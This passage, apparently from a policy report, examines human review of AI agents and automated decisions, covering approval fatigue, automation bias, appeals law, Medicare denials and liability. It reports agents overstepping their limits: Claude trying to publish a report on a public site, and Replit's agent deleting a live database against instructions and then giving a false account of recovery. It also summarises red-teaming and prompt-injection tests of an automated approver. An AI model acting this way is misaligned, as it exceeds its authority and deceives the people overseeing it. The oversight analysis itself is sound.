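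People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, and the automated reviewer blocked about 54%. People who set rules blocked roughly 40%, letting 148 of about 245 through.

Those participants caught a far larger share than Anthropic's testers, and the study's design may explain why. Participants answered only 18 requests, rather than dozens, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so anyone paying attention soon found some. The requests described consequences in everyday language, and all participants had practised on examples first. Their only task was to supervise the agent, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done.

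Workplaces are moving away from these favourable conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activity compounds with the number of agents. If ten agents each make 18 requests a day, their supervisor has 180 to answer. The paper adds that reviewers who stop engaging may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

### Following the machine too far, or not far enough

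Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, but automation bias can affect a single decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors caused by automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, as when one of the shop's staff pays a false refund claim because the agent rated it honest. A person makes an error of omission by failing to notice a problem that the machine did not flag.

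*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but wrong advice still misled many radiologists who could probably have read the image correctly by themselves.

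Other studies have found a weaker effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists and found that about 7% of the time, AI advice led them to make an error they would otherwise have avoided, which is the clearest form of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that many of those reporting the bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. It found much weaker evidence of the bias where experts did tasks close to their normal work.

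The effort needed to correct an error matters, as well as the reviewer's expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's labels. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A company that wants its staff to reject bad recommendations should make rejection as quick as approval. Many systems make rejection slower by asking for a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees.

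People can also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

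The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so the study came close to testing the awareness that Article 14 requires. Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory advice no less than the fair advice.

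The study only simulated hiring and lending, since the applicants had added up numbers or played a game about repaying money. But in follow-up interviews, participants described pressures that are common in offices. They said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

### Whether adding a person improves decisions

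*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers consider small. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

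In two tasks from one of these studies, the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 81% of bird photographs correctly, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. But people alone could spot only 55% of fake hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they scored 69%, less than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it override the AI when it is right.

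AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. That weakens the argument that human review raises average accuracy. But average accuracy treats all errors alike, so it doesn't settle whether human approval is worthwhile. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten harmless refunds but stops one wrongful eviction would lower average accuracy and might still be worth having.

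The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten told participants, in any condition, which answers were correct. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session without practice or feedback.

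When people received feedback, a human and an AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without feedback they performed 0.17 worse, although both estimates are uncertain. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with worse results when people received no feedback, and probably with better results when they did. No experiment in the collection varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. An employer could test the effect of feedback inexpensively.

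### Does oversight give bad systems cover?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official when something goes wrong.

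The EDPS rejects many of the same assumptions, including that oversight can make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, and its suppliers had counted on doctors to notice. Many doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that explanations will help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations reduced the clinicians' accuracy when they came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

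A third assumption is that people who have the right to override a system are free to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The case managers who worked with nH Predict faced similar pressure.

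A reasonable reply to Green is that removing the person doesn't repair the algorithm, and that review does work in some conditions, as the bird photographs and Yan's simulated day suggest. The EDPS takes this view, treating oversight as one safeguard among several that can be effective if reviewers have the means to intervene, the relevant information, real power to override, and intentions that fit the role.

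Green's own proposal allows for this. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could then review and approve the plan. The dispute is therefore mostly about the burden of proof. Green's position is stronger here because untested review has performed so badly. An organisation that has never measured how well its reviewers perform isn't ready to use a system that it wouldn't use without them.

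### Designing a review that works

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer, larger approvals. Claude Code users reject 3% of single requests but 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with a plan. The difference doesn't measure errors caught, since a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. For example, someone who approves "remove unused files" hasn't agreed that a particular folder is unused.

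Cutting the number of approval requests is not enough by itself to stop overreach. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, yet more overreach got through. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved most of what they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval.

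A second approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, and the EDPS notes that some radiology departments already encourage it. The disadvantage is that the reviewer has to do the whole task. At the shop, staff would have to investigate each refund claim from scratch, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. The approach makes more sense for a cancer scan or a dismissal.

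Deciding first can also make people stubborn. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether the advice was right or wrong. A department that adopts this method should therefore send disagreements to a second person who hasn't seen either answer.

Planted test cases show directly whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. The EDPS recommends planted tests for other kinds of oversight but gives no figures for how much they help. Anthropic's experiment used the same method once per person.

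Test cases also supply the catch rate that the threshold formula needs. If the shop plants 50 false claims over a few months and staff find 40, the measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The result may be too optimistic if planted errors are more frequent or more obvious than real ones, so the shop should copy some planted errors from mistakes it discovered late. It also has to make sure that a planted claim can't lead to a real payment.

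Protected time is a sensible condition, but the evidence for it is mixed. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often the bias occurred, possibly because there were too few cases to detect a difference. More time can't help a reviewer whose screen leaves out the deciding fact or whose manager punishes disagreement.

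Organisations can also measure how often reviewers override the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate this high warrants a closer look, but it doesn't show whether officers catch the system's errors. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, officers who corrected every error and nothing else would follow it in 95% of cases, but so would officers who overrode one case in 20 at random and left nearly all the errors in place.

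Counting overrides becomes useful when somebody also checks whether they were right. One reason to check is that, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. Telling reviewers the results would give them the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

### Approval by another machine

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which software approves most actions. The software's clearest advantage is that it doesn't get tired, so its fiftieth decision is as good as its first. Its developers can also test and strengthen it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic made changes, the software missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught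 about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Another test concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. This is weaker evidence that the check works than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

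A machine approver has its own version of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that audits code trusts another program's assurances too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a pilot study, gave AI agents false medical findings and found that their response depended on the findings' apparent source. If the checker and the agent are similar models, the same thing may also fool both.

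In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked. If the check had only sent those commands to the user as routine requests, most of them might have run. Users would probably look harder at a rare warning than at a routine request, but a company shouldn't depend on that. Anthropic makes the check block the most serious actions, such as sending private code outside the company, even if the user approves them. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

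People still have to decide what the checker should refuse. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Software can detect that the site is public, but the company has to decide whether the report may be public, and the checker can only apply that decision. The improvements after Apollo's tests came mainly from this kind of information, including rules about which data may go where. People also have to decide how many harmless actions they will let the checker block to stop one harmful one.

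Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight by natural persons, so a second program can't satisfy it. An automated approver also doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision made by two programs is still solely automated.

Ordinary users may not be the right people to write the rules. Many Claude Code users have written permissions so broad that they allow nearly everything, and most of Yan's participants avoided committing themselves. An employer could set narrow defaults for everyone and let users loosen them only for work they can undo. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But people in one experiment missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so that advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare and the reviewer can see what the change will do.

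## Appeal, reversal and responsibility after the decision

If people seldom catch a machine's mistakes before it acts, an organisation can let it act and correct the mistakes afterwards. The organisation tells the person affected about the decision and the reasons for it, lets them ask a member of staff to review it, and reverses it if it was wrong.

Reviewing decisions only on appeal costs less than checking them all beforehand because staff see only the disputed ones. Suppose a shop lets its refund agent refuse claims, and 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. If staff reviewed all 1,000 first, at €4 each, the shop would pay €4,000 and catch 40 of the errors. Suppose instead that the shop waits for appeals, and 20 of the 50 wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 30 who were rightly refused. Reviewing these 50 appeals at €8 each costs €400, and staff catch 18 of the 20 errors. The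 shop pays €3,600 less, but 32 customers go without money they are owed, compared with 10 if staff had reviewed every refusal.

An appeal can bring in facts the agent never had, such as a photograph of a broken kettle. But people appeal only against mistakes that hurt them. A customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will not complain, so the shop needs another way to find mistaken refunds.

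### Four rights to a human review

| Law | When a person can get a review | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a significant decision | Hears the person's view and reconsiders |
| UK's 2025 Act | After a significant decision made solely by software | Hears the person's view and reconsiders |
| California, privacy rules | When a business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Evaluates the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the result |
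| Colorado, SB 26-189 | After an unfavourable decision that software materially influenced, where review is commercially reasonable | Considers the primary evidence and does not default to the output |

Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the case is complex. Article 22(3) does not require it to suspend the decision in the meantime. A driver who loses an account on 1 March might therefore go without fares until 1 April while waiting for an answer.

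To contest a decision, people also need to know roughly why it went against them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

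The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is more specific about the review itself. The reviewer must have training and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The person affected can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and can correct wrong facts but can't demand a correction to a prediction or score. A loan applicant could have someone else's missed payment removed, but would then depend on the lender to reconsider.

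Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, so the court challenge that is holding up enforcement can now proceed. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable must weigh the possible harm to the person against factors such as cost and the availability of qualified staff, and must support any refusal with specific evidence. This makes it harder to refuse every appeal over a $200 credit limit by saying that reviews are expensive.

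The August draft of those rules went further than the statute. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), it gave companies 45 days to finish a review and required them to pause the unfavourable outcome in the meantime, where possible. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and had to work without the software's help. These conditions address known weaknesses of human review, since employees have reason to agree with the machine's answer if their boss made the original decision or if they see that answer before reviewing the case.

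The Colorado law leaves out many decisions. It does not treat fraud prevention as a consequential decision, so a customer whose bank freezes their account on suspicion of fraud may have no right to this review. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the law generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and that the state's law department says the Colorado law does not apply to state and local governments. People can't sue under the law. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and until 2030 the Attorney General must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

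### Few people appeal, and most of them win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans involved in the nursing home dispute. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software contributed to them.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

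The 80% reversal rate among appeals can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. About 9% of all denials were reversed. The overall error rate was therefore about 9% if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98% if every one was wrong. The appeal figures alone can't narrow that range.

A random sample gives a better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimates that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. That year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won just over 80% of the time. For every 1,000 denials, the two sets of figures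 together would look roughly like this:

| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Correctly denied | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

On these numbers, a patient with a wrongful denial was about 27 times as likely to appeal as a patient with a correct one, yet more than half of the wrongful denials went unchallenged. The table counts every successful appeal as the correction of a wrongful denial. But some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, which would mean that more of the wrongful denials stood.

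A high success rate on appeal is a warning about the original decisions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines requests to enter a nursing facility after a hospital stay. In June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all the denials, and some that nobody appealed may also have been wrong. naviHealth, the company behind the nH Predict algorithm, handled half of all the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. These figures do not show that the algorithm caused the errors, because they concern admission, whereas nH Predict estimated the length of a stay.

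The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. An insurer that expects an outsider to check its work has a motive to be careful. (The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it does not show a fall from 2024.)

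A company could improve its apparent record by rejecting more appeals, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor target for managers. Checking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would be more informative. A shop, for example, could have staff investigate 20 refusals a week without telling them which customers had complained.

### What a reversal cannot restore

A successful appeal may correct one decision without fixing what caused the error. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing home association, who described helping residents appeal to continue their stays as many as 12 times and "winning every time". The chair is not a neutral witness, because nursing homes earn money when residents stay. But if an insurer lost 12 times over the same patient, it should have changed how it made the decision. An organisation that reverses a decision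 ought to look for others with the same fault, including decisions about people who never complained.

Some losses are permanent by the time an appeal succeeds. The woman in Wisconsin won her case, and a judge could order payment for the missed weeks but could not give her back the time. A tenant may win after the landlord has let the flat to somebody else. A company that sends medical records to the wrong person can apologise but can't undo the disclosure. Some people had died by the time the government abandoned Robodebt, so refunds could not help them.

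Other people never find out that there was a decision to appeal. If recruitment software ranks an applicant 200th and the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the applicant may assume that the job attracted stronger candidates.

Acting before a review therefore suits decisions that do little harm while the person waits, such as a mistaken block on a bank card. An eviction needs a check beforehand, or at least a pause long enough for an appeal. Colorado's August draft would have created a presumption in favour of review where someone faced the severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. But if the denial is irreversible, a review helps only if the company has paused it.

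### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When an appeal comes too late to prevent harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible if a learning system made the decision, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually hold people responsible for a machine if they could have predicted what it would do and had enough control to prevent it. Developers of learning systems deliberately give up some of that control by letting the system's behaviour depend on data it meets later. If neither the developer nor the operator could have predicted a harmful action, Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. The machine can't sensibly be blamed either, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

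In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez's distraction, but they also criticised Uber for its safety assessments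 and for failing to address people's tendency to lose attention when a machine is driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, since watching the road was the whole job. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and only that person faced criminal charges. An employer can do the same by giving an employee 180 approval requests a day and disciplining them for the one they misjudge. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from management research to ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. A company that exceeds that number should bear most of the blame for what the expert misses.

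One reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to delegate can be responsible. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that an organisation's choice to let an AI agent act without prior human review should create legal duties. The shop can find out that its agent gets about 2% of refunds wrong, even though it can't predict which ones. If it then uses the agent, it knowingly accepts those errors, much as the owner of an aggressive dog accepts that the dog may bite somebody.

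This reply covers most ordinary mistakes. It is weaker when nobody had reason to expect the kind of harm that occurred, or when the person who delegated knew very little. Someone who pays $20 a month for a personal agent has no practical way to test it, but the company that trained it does.

Another reply is that organisations can be responsible even when no individual is. A harmful decision may result from a budget set by one department, a deadline set by another and training data that a third bought years ago. Each person involved may deserve little blame, but the company can still compensate the victim and change its methods. This may not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished, a problem the philosopher John Danaher called a "retribution gap" in 2016. The wish to punish somebody also helps create moral crumple zones.

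Matthias's argument is strongest as a claim about moral blame. The law often makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were at fault, for example when a defective product injures a customer. Legislators can extend that approach to automated decisions without settling whether anyone is morally to blame.

### The chatbot that misstated a refund policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt read in a chatbot's reply that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt booked, flew and applied, and Air Canada refused because it did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with this rule.

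In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal member observed that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to think one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

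The decision against Air Canada gives only limited support to the claim that companies are responsible for what their AI does, though it is often cited as proof. As a small-claims ruling, it does not bind other courts. It also rested on negligence, since the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal did not have to consider what would happen if the chatbot had granted the refund itself.

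Still, Moffatt did better than Mr Pintarich, who also relied on an automated message about money. Mr Pintarich lost because no official had reached the decision stated in the message, whereas Moffatt's claim did not depend on what anyone at Air Canada had thought.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and user

Air Canada was the only defendant in its case, but many organisations buy their software from other companies. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other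 applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings show that a supplier can take on legal duties when a customer delegates a task to it, though neither decided whether Workday had discriminated.

Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and the companies that use their products when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. The version that the Colorado General Assembly first considered made each liable for its relative share of the fault, but exempted a developer if a customer used the software in a way the developer had neither intended nor advertised. It also voided contract terms that required one party to cover liability for the other's discrimination. Without such a rule, a large supplier could use its standard contract to pass the whole cost to a small employer.

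Responsibility is harder to divide when one agent hires another. Tomašev and colleagues call for "liability firebreaks", which would stop agents from passing responsibility endlessly along a chain.

### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew of their actions or saw the terms. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant in 2026.

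This rule makes online trade possible, but it can be hard on someone whose agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the woman travelling to Milan tells her agent to spend no more than €500, and it books a €600 room. The hotel never saw her limit, so it can probably hold her to the booking. The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes, such as typing 11 rooms instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. But it was written for a person's own slip when using someone else's program, and it probably would not cover an error by her agent.

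The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Countries can also adopt an exception that prevents the other party from relying on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. For example, a hotel would have no reason to question a booking for one €600 room, but it should wonder about an order for 200 rooms from a traveller who has only ever booked one. A signed payment mandate would help the traveller show what the hotel knew.

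The exception depends on what somebody knew, which is difficult to establish when programs trade with each other. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program found almost no other offers, so it used the price its programmer had set for such an event, 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software, which was automatically closing some customers' positions, bought at that price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

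Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 if the market data failed, not to exploit anyone's error, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

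The majority's approach works for a fixed program, which does only what its author wrote. It fits learning systems less well, because a price that emerged from training may not reflect anything the programmer thought about. Lord Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought about the price, but it would leave traders unsure whether a surprising bargain was final.

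Many failures by AI agents are settled before a court has to decide who is responsible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin recovered the data, so nobody had to decide who would pay for its loss.

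### What the records must contain

None of these rules helps much if nobody can show what happened. A usable record of a delegated decision would contain at least the following:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Who granted the authority, and in what role | Whether that person was entitled to grant it |
| The scope and expiry date in force at the time | Whether the system exceeded its limits, or somebody set them badly |
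| The version of the system, with its settings and instructions | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| The evidence it used, and where that came from | Whether the facts or the reasoning were wrong |
| What it did, including any work it passed to other agents | Which step caused the harm |
| Who approved the action, and what they saw | Whether the approval was a real check |
| Any appeal, and its result | Whether the organisation corrected similar decisions |

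Suppose the shop's agent refuses a claim for a €180 coat because the courier's records show a delivery, but that delivery was for another order. The shop could find the mix-up in the evidence log. If the head of customer service had authorized the agent only to pay claims, not to refuse them, the shop could confirm this in the record of the agent's scope and would then look to the technicians who configured it. If an employee approved the refusal on a screen that left out the order number, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen. Without these records, the shop would probably blame the employee, whose name is on the refusal.

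The approval record is the record most likely to be an empty formality, because a name and a time show only that someone clicked to approve. Colorado's August draft could have required companies to keep evidence that a decision-maker had exercised independent judgement, and it required a reviewer on appeal to give written reasons and list the evidence considered.

The log should come from software outside the agent, because a model's explanation of its own action may be no more reliable than the action. Replit's agent, for example, gave Lemkin a false account of what he could recover. The log also has to be kept long enough to be used in a dispute. Colorado requires companies to keep records for at least three years after a decision, and suggests including version identifiers and lists of changes. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs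 for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for the Wisconsin patient, who waited more than a year for a ruling, and for Moffatt, who waited 15 months.

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. It also produced no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. But customers won't always have a screenshot, and someone whom an automated agent rejects without any conversation will have no exchange to capture.

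## Extending and withdrawing authority as a system learns

A shop tests its refund agent before letting it pay claims of up to €250 without asking, and finds that 2% of the proposed refunds are wrong. That figure applies only to the version tested. If the supplier installs a new model six months later, the overall error rate might fall to 1.5% while the rate for electrical goods rises to 6%. Under the formula used to set the €250 limit, staff should then review any refund for electrical goods above about €83, but the agent can still pay up to €250 because nobody at the shop has looked at the limit again.

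A system that keeps adjusting its rules to new data can also change without a new version. Even software that stays the same becomes less accurate when fraudsters find a new trick. In all these cases, the evidence that justified the system's authority no longer describes how it performs.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let government agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. They argued that an agency using a self-learning algorithm would not know which rules had produced a decision, and would in effect hand its rule-making power to the software.

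The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but restricted how agencies may use it. The judges read the law as allowing an agency to apply only rules and criteria it has defined in advance. The agency must keep control of the algorithm as it changes, so that it can explain clearly and in detail to the person affected how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision.

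For example, a housing agency could not let software adjust its scoring of grant applications every night and issue refusals the next morning. But the agency could retrain the model in January, test it, and have an official approve the new version before using it. The ruling also allows agencies to use a self-revising system to advise an official who makes the decision, and it does not cover private companies.

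The ruling does not define validation, so an official who signs off a new model without testing it might satisfy the wording while knowing as little about the model's rules as the senators feared. Stopping a model from changing is not enough either. If nobody can explain how a complex model reached its result, the agency fails the requirement to explain, even if the model has been the same for years.

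The Conseil constitutionnel also pointed to other conditions. The agency must state that it used an algorithm and disclose the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't disclose them without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. Whoever hears an administrative appeal can't rely solely on the algorithm either. A person must be involved from the start in decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

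### Approving changes in advance

The French approach requires someone to validate each revision. This is slow for a supplier that improves its product every month, so US medical device regulators have tried approving a range of changes at once.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a device again if the maker changes it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. According to guidance the FDA finalised in 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release a change without another application if the change fits the plan and passes its tests.

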